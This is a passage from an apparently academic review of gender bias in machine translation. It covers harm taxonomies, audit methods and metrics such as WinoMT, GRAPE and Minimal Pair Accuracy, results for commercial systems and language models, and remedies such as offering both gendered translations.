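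All four Spanish versions are correct in this case, so a test of accuracy would not detect the problem. But a user who knows that the boss is a woman still has to change *el jefe* to *la jefa*. Men can also have to make corrections, as when a male secretary translates a sentence about himself and the translator outputs *la secretaria*. Women bear more of this harm only if the forms they need are missing more often, which depends on the translator's defaults and on what people use it for.

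Outside translation, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues also treat quality of service as a separate category in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022). They reviewed 172 publications and classified the harms as representational, allocative, quality-of-service, interpersonal or societal. They kept the first three names because they found strong agreement on them in the pioneering research on responsible machine learning. They also wanted a short list that people who know little about the subject could use.

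These are good practical reasons, but they don't show that working badly for a group is a different kind of harm from distributing something unfairly. The categories often occur together, since Shelby and colleagues found more than one type of harm in about 80% of the publications. Translation researchers also don't seem to share whatever agreement Shelby and colleagues found elsewhere.

Garg et al. and Savoldi et al. differ only slightly. Both say that a user who has to change the gender in a translation gets worse service. Savoldi et al. treat this as a type of allocational harm, while Garg et al. give it a separate category, which keeps readers from mistaking the extra editing for a lost job or loan. Currey et al. differ more because they call the gap representational, so the harm concerns how people see women rather than what a user gets.

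### The biography example

When a system translates "I was born in Mumbai" as *sono nato a Mumbai* in the woman's biography, the masculine ending misdescribes her, may take up her time and may mislead her readers. The classifications cover different parts of this harm.

| Source | Kind of harm | What goes wrong | Which part of the example it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currey and colleagues | Representational | Translations are worse for one gender | The misdescription |
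| Attanasio and colleagues | Representational | The model relies on stereotypes | Little of it, because no stereotype links men to Mumbai |
| Fleisig and Fellbaum | Allocational, and also representational if a stereotype is involved | Performance is worse for one gender | The mistake, but not who bears its cost |
| Savoldi and colleagues | Representational, which can imply allocational | Misrepresentation makes the service less useful | The misdescription and the lost time |
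| Gupta and colleagues | Representational, which can contribute to allocational | Under-representation, and errors that make the system less useful | The misdescription and the lost time |
| Garg and colleagues | Representational and quality-of-service | The user gets only one of several correct versions | The lost time |

The same wrong ending rarely both wastes her time and misleads readers, because readers never see the endings she corrects. To measure either harm, a researcher therefore has to know what people do with the translations, as well as how many endings are wrong.

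After correcting the ending, she may still mind that the software described her as a man, even if nobody else ever sees the mistake. None of the classifications in the table covers this effect separately, though some later theories do.

The example also favours the allocational reading because the user is the woman being described. If the user were a male journalist, the translation would misdescribe her just as badly, but his extra work would not show that the translator serves women worse than men.

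### From a measured gap to a stated harm

Saunders and Byrne cited a gap in quality as a reason for their 2020 paper on reducing gender bias in translation. They wrote, "Translations are better for sentences involving men and for sentences containing stereotypical gender roles." Blodgett and colleagues quote this in their survey as an example of a motivation without normative reasoning.

The survey's appendix lists Saunders and Byrne's technique under representational harms, but not their motivation. This seems odd at first, because the survey counts differences in performance among those harms, and the quotation seems to report one. The survey thus seems to treat the gap between men and women as a representational harm when Saunders and Byrne measure it, but not when they give it as their reason for measuring it.

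Blodgett and colleagues don't explain the difference. They probably sorted motivations by what the researchers said was wrong, and Saunders and Byrne said only that some translations were worse. If so, lower quality isn't a harm until someone argues that it is. That would be awkward for Currey and colleagues, who rely on the survey for the term "representational bias" but also describe only a difference in quality.

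To turn the remark by Saunders and Byrne into a claim about users, a researcher would have to show that women need translations about women more often than men do, and that the mistakes create extra work for those women or leave them with a worse text. The researcher would also need to state a normative principle, perhaps that a service open to everyone shouldn't require more work from one gender, so that people who disagree with it know what they are disputing.

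A claim that the mistakes harm the people described needs other support. The researcher would have to show that the mistakes survive into texts that other people read, and explain what is wrong with presenting a woman as a man. Savoldi and colleagues collect linguistic evidence that could help. Feminine job titles often have lower status than masculine ones. In French, a *couturier* is a fashion designer, but a *couturière* is a seamstress. Writers also tend to mark women as exceptions. In one collection of texts, the linguist Suzanne Romaine found 155 doctors explicitly labelled as female, with phrases such as "lady doctor", and only 14 labelled as male. A system that translates a female doctor as a man therefore repeats an old assumption that doctors are men.

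A claim about readers would need evidence that such translations change what they believe or do. The studies of job advertisements come close to providing that evidence, but they tested wording in general, not machine translations.

In the survey's case study of African-American English, Blodgett and colleagues wanted researchers to connect the performance of toxicity filters with the history of prejudice against the dialect's speakers. Researchers could use the linguistic evidence about women in the same way when making an argument about translation.

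An argument of this kind is needed because a gap in quality might be harmless. A translation system may do worse on sentences about chess than on sentences about football, and nobody would call this unfair to chess players. Savoldi and colleagues make a similar point about nouns such as "fighter", which one model tended to treat as masculine in a test. Citing Blodgett's later work, they say that this tendency is not objectionable in itself, and they suggest checking whether it matches an existing harmful association or leads to unequal service.

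A translator with no performance gap between genders isn't necessarily harmless either. Savoldi and colleagues report that all the translation benchmarks they reviewed measure bias as a difference in average performance between genders. A translator that got the gender wrong equally often for men and women would show no difference, but it would still misdescribe a lot of people.

### Theories of representational harm since 2020

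Later researchers have tried to define representational harm more precisely, and they disagree on whether a quality gap is one. Katzman and colleagues divide the harms of image-labelling software into four types: reifying social groups (treating them as natural and fixed), stereotyping them, demeaning them and erasing them. They then looked at five ways of measuring unfairness, including comparing performance between groups, and concluded that each can be used to study all four types of harm.

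Katzman and colleagues give examples of how differences in software's performance can cause different harms. Applying the label "doctor" more accurately to men is stereotyping. Applying the label "human" more accurately to white people is demeaning. Recognising objects better in photographs from richer parts of the world erases people elsewhere. Since a difference in performance doesn't show which harm a researcher had in mind, Katzman and colleagues recommend that researchers state it.

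The example about objects supports the choice of Currey and colleagues. The software labels the objects around some people less accurately, without mislabelling the people themselves. Likewise, a translation system that gets "dour" wrong only in the sentence about a woman doesn't misstate anyone's gender. If poor labelling of household objects can erase a group, then perhaps poor translation of the rest of a sentence can too. The comparison isn't exact, because the objects may be part of a group's way of life, while the word "dour" is not part of being a woman.

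Perfect performance can also be a warning sign. Katzman and colleagues describe software that appears to label everyone's gender correctly from photographs, which is impossible because gender isn't always visible. Such software reifies gender by treating it as something anyone can see. Translation tests that include only women and men have a similar weakness, since a translation system could get a perfect score without having any form for a non-binary person.

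Katzman and colleagues distinguish harms to individuals from representational harms, which affect the standing of a whole group. They count software assigning people a gender without asking as a harm to those individuals. A pattern of such cases can cause representational harm, since misgendering, for instance, can be demeaning. On this view, one *sono nato* harms one woman, while the same mistake across thousands of texts harms women generally, including those who never use a translator. An average over many sentences is therefore better evidence of representational harm than a single example, but it doesn't measure the time each user loses.

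They also warn that remedies can conflict. Removing all gender labels stops software from reifying gender but can hide women. Translators face a similar choice, because neutral wording avoids wrong gender endings but makes women less visible.

Other definitions of representational harm would exclude most quality gaps. *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (2023) defines it as a systematic association of marginalised groups with negative perceptions and stereotypes in language models. A translation system that garbled sentences about women without insulting or stereotyping them would not cause representational harm under this definition, however large the gap in quality.

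Chien and Danks proposed in 2024 that representational harms are the negative effects of a system's behaviour on people's minds. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) summarise these effects as changes in people's understanding of identity, their stress, and their feelings about themselves and their relationships. Under this definition, a quality gap is at most a possible cause of representational harm. To find the harm, researchers would have to study the woman's reaction to *sono nato* or her readers' beliefs. Lost time would count only if it affected her state of mind, for example by causing stress.

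Corvi and colleagues start from speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin developed to describe what people do by speaking. The theory distinguishes the words someone says, the act they perform by saying them, and the effects of that act. For example, the words "Can you pass the salt?" make a request, and the effect may be that someone passes the salt. In Corvi and colleagues' account, a system's output can amount to an act such as stereotyping, demeaning or erasing a group. The representational harm is an effect of that act, the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy.

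This paper treats unequal service differently. Quality-of-service and allocational harms *enact* a hierarchy, meaning they distribute power, status, resources or opportunities along its lines. A quality-of-service harm usually happens as soon as the system produces its output. An allocational harm may come later, for example after a person has reviewed the system's recommendation about a loan. This groups worse performance with unfair allocation rather than with representational harm, which is close to how Savoldi and colleagues classify it. Wallach, who co-wrote the 2020 survey, also co-wrote this paper, and so has not kept to the survey's classification.

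The definition also makes the direction of a gap matter. If a translator did worse on sentences about men, the gap would not follow the usual hierarchy between men and women, so under this theory it would be hard to call it a quality-of-service harm. Garg and colleagues, by contrast, report the size of the difference in BLEU but not its direction, and count any larger difference as more bias.

The theory applies less clearly to a single mistranslation. Corvi and colleagues list failing to recognise an individual or a group as a form of erasure, and *sono nato* seems to do this to a woman. But they say that an output can entrench a hierarchy only if it first brings the hierarchy, or one of the groups in it, to the reader's attention. *Sono nato a Mumbai* hardly does this, because an Italian reader sees an ordinary remark by a man and has no reason to think about women. Someone would notice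 the erasure only by comparing the Italian with what the woman wrote or meant.

Corvi and colleagues built their framework to identify particular kinds of output, and they say it would need some adaptation to compare performance or count how often things occur. A masculine default is hard to recognise in any one output. Researchers can detect it by comparing many translations with their sources, or by giving a translation system many sentences that don't specify gender and counting the gendered forms it produces.

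## Audits with sentences that leave gender open

The Hungarian sentence *ő egy orvos* can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", because *ő* means both "he" and "she". In August 2020 Google Translate translated it as "he is a doctor", and *ő egy bébiszitter* as "she is a babysitter". Neither translation is a mistake in itself, so researchers look for bias by putting hundreds of occupations into the same sentence, translating them all and counting how often each gender appears.

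"Lower quality" has no direct meaning in these audits, because the sentences have no correct gender that the system could get wrong more often for women. Any harm has to lie in the pattern of genders the system produces, which may show under-representation, stereotyping or both. The two can partly cancel out in the totals.

### Early audits

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, took 1,019 occupations from US labour statistics and put them into simple sentences in 12 languages, including Hungarian, Turkish, Chinese and Swahili. Google Translate's English versions had a masculine pronoun in 59% of sentences, a feminine one in 12% and a neutral one in 16%. The researchers couldn't identify a pronoun in the rest. For science and engineering jobs, 72% of the translations were masculine and 4% feminine, compared with 50% and 23% for healthcare jobs.

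The results varied widely by source language. About 34% of the translations from Finnish and Hungarian were feminine, but none from Japanese were. Most translations from Basque were neutral.

Prates and colleagues accepted that a machine translator might reflect an unequal society, but held that it should not exaggerate the inequality. Women's average share of the listed occupations in the United States was 36%, while only 12% of the translated sentences had a feminine pronoun. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the 12% is a share of all sentences, including those with a neutral pronoun or none. Among sentences with a gendered pronoun, about 17% were feminine, which is still less than half of women's share of the jobs. It is also debatable whether American workforce figures are the right standard for sentences in other languages, such as Swahili.

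Cho, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns*, set a stricter standard. If nothing in a sentence indicates gender, they want the translator to use neutral wording such as "the person" or, failing that, to use each gender equally often. They combined 735 occupations and 324 positive or negative descriptions with formal and informal pronouns and with polite and plain endings, which gave them 4,236 Korean sentences. For each set of sentences they calculated

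P = √(p_w × p_m + p_n),

where p_w, p_m and p_n are the shares of feminine, masculine and neutral translations. The score is 0 if every translation has the same gender and 1 if all are neutral. Without any neutral translations, it can't exceed 0.5, the score for an even split. On average, Google Translate scored 0.30, and two Korean services, Naver Papago and Kakao Translator, scored 0.25 and 0.12.

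A higher score does not always mean less bias. Suppose half of the occupations in a test are stereotypically male and half stereotypically female, and a translator follows the stereotype every time. It scores 0.5, the same as a translator that picks a gender at random. Cho and colleagues found a milder case of this in their results. Google scored slightly higher than Papago on occupations, with 7% feminine translations against 5%. But Google tended to use "she" for jobs like fashion designer and hairdresser, while Papago often used it for researchers and engineers.

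Cho and colleagues distinguish bias caused by the number of men in the training text, which corresponds to under-representation, from bias caused by social prejudice, which corresponds to stereotyping. Their score combines the two, so they also had to look at which jobs the systems translated as feminine.

Wording that has nothing to do with gender also affected the results. Google's translations were feminine 20% of the time with the informal Korean pronoun *kyay*, but never with the formal *ku salam*, which literally means "the person". Cho and colleagues suspect that formal texts such as news articles and technical reports mention men more often. An audit that uses a single sentence pattern, as most do, may therefore give a misleading figure for the translator overall.

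### What an unbiased translator would do

Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, define bias as exaggerating the existing division of work between men and women. They reject equal shares as a standard because men and women are not equally common in most jobs. In April 2020 they used Google Translate to put 742 Hungarian occupations into English, leaving out words that already indicate gender, such as *színésznő* (actress). Prates and colleagues had been less careful, since one of their examples of bias is *ápolónő*, a word for "nurse" that ends in the Hungarian word for "woman".

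Google Translate gave the same output each time for the same sentence, so it couldn't make 73% of statisticians women, which is their share in Hungary. Farkas and Németh therefore compare it with the best that such a translator could do, which is to use the majority's pronoun every time. Always using "she" for statisticians would leave out the 27% who are men. Google used "he", which left out the 73% who are women. The bias score is the extra error divided by the smallest possible error:

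B = (73 − 27) / 27 ≈ 1.7.

The score is 0 if the translator uses the majority's pronoun. Otherwise, it rises steeply for jobs held almost entirely by one gender. The highest value in the study was 173, so an average can depend heavily on a few occupations. The percentages of wrong pronouns are easier to interpret. Farkas and Németh calculated them against the Hungarian workforce, the US workforce and a survey in which Hungarians rated 100 of the occupations as masculine or feminine.

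| Yardstick | Wrong pronoun, all occupations | Wrong pronoun, women's occupations | Wrong pronoun, men's occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian workforce | 35% | 67% | 14% |
| US workforce | 44% | 73% | 22% |
| Hungarian public opinion | 20% | 50% | 4.5% |

By every measure, Google Translate used "he" for women's occupations much more often than "she" for men's. Its pronouns also matched public opinion more closely than the actual makeup of the Hungarian workforce. For the occupations in the survey, 20% of the pronouns conflicted with opinion and 30% with the workforce.

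Public opinion is a strange standard for an unbiased translator, because a translator that repeated every popular stereotype would get a perfect score. Farkas and Németh interpret the lower figure as less bias, but the closer match with opinion is better evidence that Google Translate stereotypes people than that it treats them fairly.

Audit results for the same occupation can be opposite depending on the benchmark. In Hungary, 58% of dancers and choreographers are women, and Google Translate used "she" for a dancer.

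| Yardstick | What an unbiased translator does | Verdict on always using "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Uses "she" half the time | Biased: "she" appears twice as often as it should |
| Workforce, in proportion | Uses "she" 58% of the time | Biased: "she" appears 1.7 times as often as it should |
| Workforce, majority only | Always uses "she" | Unbiased |
| Public opinion | Always uses "she" if most people see dancing as feminine | Unbiased, if they do |

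The majority rule allows a translator to leave out every male dancer. In a country where 51% of doctors are men, it would also allow the translator to make every doctor a man, which would leave out nearly half of the profession.

The right standard depends on the harm. If the complaint is that translations give readers a false picture of who does which job, it makes sense to compare women's share of each job in the translations with their share in the workforce. Equal shares for men and women are a better standard, though a more political one, when the complaint is that women are hard to find in translated text. Neither standard helps the individual doctor in the sentence, whose gender would be wrong about half the time even if the translator chose each gender equally often.

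Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, look at a model's probabilities instead of its final choice. They compare English sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair" with versions that use "he" or "she". They randomly sample 128 translations of each sentence from the model and calculate the entropy of the genders, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If the mechanic is a man in every translation, the entropy is 0. If the genders split evenly, it is 1 bit, and if they split 90 to 10, it is about 0.47. A good model should have low entropy for "she" and high entropy for "they".

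The researchers tested two older translators, OPUS-MT and M2M100, from English into Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian. Models that followed a stated gender well were not necessarily uncertain when the gender was open. A technique for reducing bias also had separate effects on the two kinds of sentence. Testing a translator on sentences that state a gender therefore can't replace testing it on sentences that leave gender open.

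Even the right level of uncertainty about gender may not help the user, because a translation system that always outputs the likelier form can still use the masculine for every mechanic. Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that a system should prompt the user to clarify the meaning or offer several translations.

### Recent audits

In *Assumed Identities*, the broadest of these audits, Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) tested how six systems translate 9,805 short English texts into French and Greek. The texts, such as news reports and conversations, mention people from 436 occupational groups without indicating their gender. In one example from the paper, an English sentence describes six people entering a bar without giving any of them a gender. Google Translate's Greek version makes the doctor, CEO and plumber male and the nurse, secretary and cleaner female.

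Their measure, GRAPE, compares how often a gender appears (p) with how often a chosen yardstick says it should (p_ref):

GRAPE = (p − p_ref) / p_ref.

A score of 0 means that a gender appears as often as in the yardstick, and a score of 1 means that it appears twice as often. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues calculated the scores against both equal shares of men and women and the actual shares in the French and Greek workforces. They also grouped some of the occupations by whether people see them as men's, women's or neither. The table converts their scores for French back into the percentage of masculine translations, leaving out the few translations that kept the gender open.

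| System | All occupations | "Men's" jobs | Neutral jobs | "Women's" jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 96% | 98% | 98% | 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 98% | 93% | 39% |
| EuroLLM | 93% | 98% | 94% | 46% |
| M2M100 | 97% | 98% | 99% | 71% |
| NLLB, 600 million parameters | 96% | 98% | 97% | 54% |
| NLLB, 1.3 billion parameters | 83% | 90% | 84% | 41% |

The systems treated neutral jobs, such as visual artist, almost exactly like men's jobs, which is a masculine default. They used many more feminine forms for women's jobs, which is stereotyping. Google Translate's 55% for women's jobs is an average over jobs that mostly came out as one gender or the other, so it doesn't show that the translations of each job were balanced. The average system used one gender more than 80% of the time in 374 of the 436 groups, and only about 30 groups were reasonably balanced.

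In French, the masculine default overrode both the stereotype of secretaries as women and the actual makeup of the workforce. Most systems used masculine forms for secretaries more than 80% of the time, although over 90% of secretaries in France were women in 2023. Masculine forms were therefore at least 1.6 times as common as they would be under an equal split, and at least eight times as common as they would be if they matched the workforce.

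The researchers also argue that machine translators' gender choices reflect the past, because they correlate slightly better with stereotypes than with today's workforce. For Claude in French, for example, the correlation was 0.69 with stereotypes and 0.63 with the workforce. This evidence is weak because the differences are small and the stereotype ratings come from a 1975 study. A direct test would compare the translations with workforce figures from earlier decades.

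Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the systems tested, and it also wrote the English texts and identified the genders in the translations. This overlap probably matters little, because experts in gender studies and sociology checked the texts, and in a separate test the model identified occupation and gender correctly at least 98% of the time. It is harder to say how often such texts occur in real life. The team first searched more than 250,000 existing texts for suitable examples but found them for only 43 of the occupational groups.

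Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, tested newer language models, including the 2025 models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. They used up to 15 systems to translate 1,827 Basque sentences about 78 occupations into Spanish and French, and compared the results with employment statistics from the Basque Country. Every system favoured masculine forms.

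GPT-5's Spanish translations tracked the share of women in each job most closely, with a correlation of 0.49, while Claude Sonnet 4 had one of the weakest correlations, at 0.19. The older translator NLLB reached 0.44, so newer models were not consistently better. These correlations measure only whether jobs with more women also get more feminine translations. A system could translate most people in every job as men and still have a high correlation.

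The clearest failure was "housekeeper". Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque statistics, but the average GRAPE score in Spanish was 23.4 for the masculine, which means roughly 85% of the translations were masculine. The main exception was "nurse", which several models made mostly feminine, at a rate only about 18% above women's share of the profession. That is nearly unbiased relative to the workforce, but clearly biased towards women relative to an equal split, and it fits the stereotype.

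Murillo and colleagues say that this test covers one type of representational harm, misrepresentation, and their measure fits that claim. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues go further and say that biased translations shape how people see gender roles, and so affect hiring, career choices and pay. Their audit shows what readers would see, but not whether it has any of these effects.

### Offering both versions

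A translation system can avoid guessing gender by showing every possible version. Google began doing this for some translations in December 2018, three months after Prates and colleagues posted their study online. The company acknowledged that giving only one version had "inadvertently replicated gender biases that already existed", but didn't mention any particular research.

By August 2020, Google Translate gave both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" for *ő egy orvos*. Farkas and Németh found that this worked only for single sentences and only into English. When given several sentences or a whole document, Google Translate still chose one pronoun for each person. The Finnish text from February 2025, in which it made the doctor a man and the nurse a woman, also had two sentences.

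Garg and colleagues at Apple built a system that covers every combination of genders when a sentence mentions several people. The number of versions doubles with each person whose gender is open, so a sentence with ten such people would have 1,024 versions, far too many to generate one by one.

Apple's method instead produces a single translation with both masculine and feminine forms where the English leaves gender open. In "The lawyer fought to keep his child, who is a gangster, safe from the judge," "his" shows that the lawyer is a man, but three parts of the Spanish translation depend on the gender of the child or the judge: *hijo* or *hija* for the child, *un* or *una* before "gangster", and *del juez* or *de la jueza* for the judge. The model links each part to a person in the English sentence. The first two are both linked to the child, so choosing *hija* also selects *una* and the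 words agree.

Ordinary training data has only one version of each translation, so the researchers built a process to add the others:

1. One model finds the people in the English sentence whose gender is open.
2. Another rewrites the existing translation twice, with all of these people masculine and then with all of them feminine.
3. The process merges the two versions and marks the places where they differ.
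4. A further model links each of these places to a person.

Garg and colleagues then trained a translation model on the expanded data. From English into Spanish, the model offered alternatives for 92% of the sentences that needed them, and 94% of the sentences for which it offered alternatives did need them. For Russian, the figures were 77% and 81%. In each of the five languages with dedicated training data, the model linked at least 91% of the places where the alternatives differed to the right person. General translation quality barely changed. The model offers only masculine and feminine alternatives, so a non-binary person still has no suitable version.

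Offering both the feminine and masculine translations helps most when users know which gender they need. A woman translating "I was born in Mumbai" into Italian could select *sono nata* instead of having to notice and correct *sono nato*. She would still have to choose, but so would a man, and the software would no longer default to the masculine. Users who don't know the person's gender would still have to guess or rephrase the sentence. Those who can't read Italian would also need the software to explain how the versions differ.

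Readers benefit from having two versions of a translation only if someone chooses between them before the text reaches the reader. When a website translates its pages automatically, nobody makes that choice, and the page can hardly show both versions of every sentence. The system has to pick one, so the masculine default and the stereotypes remain.

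## Tests with sentences that state a person's gender

When an English sentence makes clear that a doctor is a woman, *el doctor* is a wrong translation into Spanish. With such sentences, researchers can count mistakes and check whether they mainly affect women, or people whose gender doesn't fit the stereotype for their job. They don't have to decide how often an unbiased translator would choose each gender.

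### How WinoMT works

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, a widely used test of this kind. It has 3,888 English sentences, each with two people, usually named by occupation, and a pronoun that refers to one of them. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" must refer to the doctor. The nurse could be a man or a woman, so only the translation of "the doctor" is scored.

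The sentences mention almost equal numbers of women and men. Half of the roles fit a stereotype, like a female nurse, and half go against one, like a female doctor. The expected gender for each job is based on US labour statistics.

Testing a translation system takes three steps:

1. The system translates every sentence into a language with grammatical gender, such as Spanish.
2. A program matches the English words with their translations, for example "the doctor" with *el doctor*.
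3. Another program works out the gender of the translated noun from its form and, in some languages, its article. *La doctora* is correct and *el doctor* is wrong.

Researchers can easily add languages because nobody has to write reference translations. The programs make mistakes, however. Native speakers who checked 100 translations for each system and language agreed with the programs 87% of the time on average, and with each other 90% of the time.

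The simplest score is gender accuracy. The gender gap, ΔG, compares men and women by their F1 scores. For men, F1 combines

precision = men translated as men / all people translated as men,

recall = men translated as men / all men in the source,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

ΔG is the F1 score for men minus the F1 score for women, so a positive number means the system handles men better. The stereotype gap, ΔS, is performance on stereotypical roles minus performance on anti-stereotypical ones. Stanovsky and colleagues also describe ΔS as a difference in F1, but Kappl (2025), in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, points out that their published code uses accuracy.

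Suppose three translators each get half of the genders right, but for different reasons. On a balanced test, with the gaps on a scale of 100, they would score as follows:

| Translator | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes everyone a man | 50% | 67 | 0 |
| Always follows the stereotype | 50% | 0 | 100 |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 0 | 0 |

ΔG therefore mostly reflects the masculine default, while ΔS reflects stereotyping. A translator that chooses at random has neither gap.

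### The 2019 results

Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial translators in up to eight languages. The systems have changed since then, but the old results show how much the two gaps can differ.

| System and target language | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Translator, German | 74.1% | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| Google Translate, French | 63.6% | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Google Translate, Spanish | 53.1% | 23.4 | 21.3 |
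| Amazon Translate, Hebrew | 50.5% | 10.3 | 47.3 |
| SYSTRAN, Arabic | 47.0% | 49.4 | 5.3 |

Microsoft's German translations were the most accurate in the study, and they were no less accurate for women overall than for men. But the system did far better with people in jobs stereotypically associated with their gender than with female doctors or male nurses. So whether a researcher found bias would depend on whether they defined it as worse performance for one gender or as reliance on stereotypes. SYSTRAN's Arabic translations showed nearly the opposite pattern, with a strong masculine default and only a small difference in accuracy between stereotypical and non-stereotypical jobs.

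In another experiment, Stanovsky and colleagues put "pretty" before the occupations of women and "handsome" before those of men. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53% to 64% in Spanish and from 38% to 49% in Russian. The pronoun already gave the gender, so a careful reader would not have needed the adjectives. The system evidently responded more readily to a stereotypical word next to the noun than to a pronoun further away. Adding adjectives is impractical as a remedy because someone would have to know each person's gender in advance to choose the right one.

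### Language models and the overlooked pronoun

In 2023, Attanasio and colleagues used WinoMT to test Flan-T5 and mT0, two language models trained to follow instructions. They used the largest versions, with 11 and 13 billion parameters, because smaller ones translated too poorly. Their accuracy figures for Spanish show how the masculine default and stereotypes combine:

| Person in the sentence | Flan-T5 | mT0 |
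|---|---|---|
| Man in a "man's" job | 95% | 94% |
| Man in a "woman's" job | 80% | 86% |
| Woman in a "woman's" job | 76% | 37% |
| Woman in a "man's" job | 39% | 12% |

Stereotypes affected both models, but mT0's masculine default had a stronger effect. Even in jobs that people associate with women, mT0 got the gender right more than twice as often for men as for women.

To find out why, Attanasio and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each source word contributed to a word choice in the translation. If a model uses the pronoun properly, "she" should contribute a lot to the choice of *la mecánica* over *el mecánico*. They report that the pronoun contributed about 14% less when the models wrongly translated a woman as a man, and that they found no such pattern when the models translated a man as a woman. They conclude that the models overlook the pronoun.

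Their evidence is less clear than this conclusion. According to the caption of the table with these figures, a negative number means a lower contribution in *correct* translations, which would reverse the finding. The pronoun also tended to contribute more in sentences about women, where the models made most of their mistakes.

The remedy based on this idea helped in Spanish. Attanasio and colleagues chose four sentences in which the pronoun had contributed very little, covering men and women in expected and unexpected jobs. They translated these by hand and put them in the prompt before each new sentence. For comparison, they did the same with four sentences picked at random.

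| Flan-T5 prompt | Spanish accuracy | Spanish ΔG | Spanish ΔS | German accuracy | German ΔG | German ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 65.1% | 7.2 | 35.1 | 67.5% | 2.3 | −1.2 |
| Random examples | 68.9% | 4.1 | 22.2 | 67.4% | 5.5 | 24.4 |
| Chosen examples | 72.2% | 2.1 | 19.6 | 69.8% | 2.3 | −10.4 |

In German, accuracy rose slightly, but the stereotype gap grew in the opposite direction, so the model was now more accurate for people whose jobs went against gender stereotypes. The gains in Spanish were also uneven. The gender gap shrank for therapists and designers but grew for farmers and veterinarians.

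The comparison also favours the chosen examples, because Attanasio and colleagues tried three versions of them and reported the best one for each language, but reported only one version of the random examples. The three versions differed in the gender given to the other person in the sentence. All the examples came from WinoMT, so it is unclear how much they would help with ordinary text.

Instructions can matter as much as examples. In *The power of Prompts*, Sant, Escolano and colleagues (2024) found that language models without instruction training were more biased than dedicated translation systems when translating from English into Catalan and Spanish. A better prompt raised the WinoMT accuracy of an instruction-trained version of Llama 2 by about 12 points in both languages.

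### Changing only the pronoun

A translator can get someone's gender right without using the pronoun. If it turns every librarian into *la bibliotecaria*, it will be right whenever the librarian is a woman. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, therefore scored WinoMT sentences as counterfactual pairs, one with "he" and one with "she". Their metric, Minimal Pair Accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the translator gets the gender right in both versions.

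This measure is much stricter than ordinary accuracy. A translator that made everyone a man or always followed the stereotype would score 0. One that chose genders at random would get about a quarter of the pairs right.

In 2026, Manna and colleagues extended the work to three language models with 7 billion parameters each. Llama2 is a general model, TowerBase is Llama2 trained further on text for translation, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained further on instructions. They also replaced "he" and "she" with "they" to measure what they call Prior Bias, the share of masculine and feminine forms that a model produces when nothing indicates gender. The table gives the Italian results for these models and for the three dedicated translators from 2025.

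| Model | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Correct pairs | Masculine with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 70% | 21% | 6% | Not measured |
| NLLB-200 | 80% | 42% | 30% | Not measured |
| mBART | 83% | 47% | 38% | Not measured |
| Llama2 | 81% | 23% | 13% | 85% |
| TowerBase | 78% | 23% | 12% | 86% |
| TowerInstruct | 73% | 52% | 37% | 75% |

Three of the six models got fewer pairs right than a coin toss would. The dedicated translators all translated "librarian" correctly in both versions, but none produced *la meccanica* for a female mechanic. They used the masculine form for a librarian when the pronoun required it, but rarely used a feminine form unless the job was associated with women. Between 62% and 82% of their correct pairs involved such jobs.

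Only training on instructions weakened the masculine default. TowerInstruct's correct pairs were split almost evenly between men's and women's jobs. Part of the improvement for women came with a loss for men, whose accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The programs found no gender in 9% to 13% of the language models' translations, all of which count as mistakes in the accuracy scores.

Both papers say that such bias can cause representational harm by perpetuating traditional roles, and allocational harm "by systematically underrepresenting women in male-dominated professions". But a translation that turns female mechanics into men underrepresents women in the text, which is a representational harm. WinoMT can't show allocational harm, because nobody needed its sentences translated.

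### Commercial systems and real sentences

A German source helps translators more than an English one because the noun itself usually shows the person's gender. *Die Managerin* can only be a woman, yet Google Translate translated it into Spanish as the masculine *el gerente*. Kappl translated part of WinoMT into German and had five commercial systems and the language model GPT-4o-mini translate the resulting 288 sentences into up to seven languages.

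GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate system in every language. In Spanish it reached 96%, compared with 67% for Google Translate. Its average ΔG was under 3, compared with about 12 across all the systems. SYSTRAN, which combines grammatical rules with statistics, reached 94% in Spanish but only 37% in Russian. GPT-4o-mini reached only 55% in Russian, where it was more accurate for people in unexpected jobs than in expected ones.

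Some of the supposed errors in Russian may be good translations. Staliūnaitė and colleagues note that the feminine word for "doctor", *vrachikha*, is rude, so Russian speakers often use the masculine *vrach* for a woman. They may show her gender in the verb instead. A program that checks only the noun would mark *vrach* as a mistake.

Translation from English into Ukrainian shows the same weakness as translation from English into Italian. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in English-Ukrainian Machine Translation Models*, Ivanovs, Welsh and Selenica (2026) found that OPUS-MT and mBART had particular trouble with women in jobs associated with men. They tried gender tagging, which adds a label for the person's gender to the source, but the results were mixed because it led to too many masculine forms.

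*ConGA* gives a different picture because it uses English sentences from TED talks instead of templates. A linguist marked the gender of each person mentioned, or noted that the English left it open, and compared this with the Italian translations. The table shows the cases where the linguist could match a person in the English with a gendered form in the Italian.

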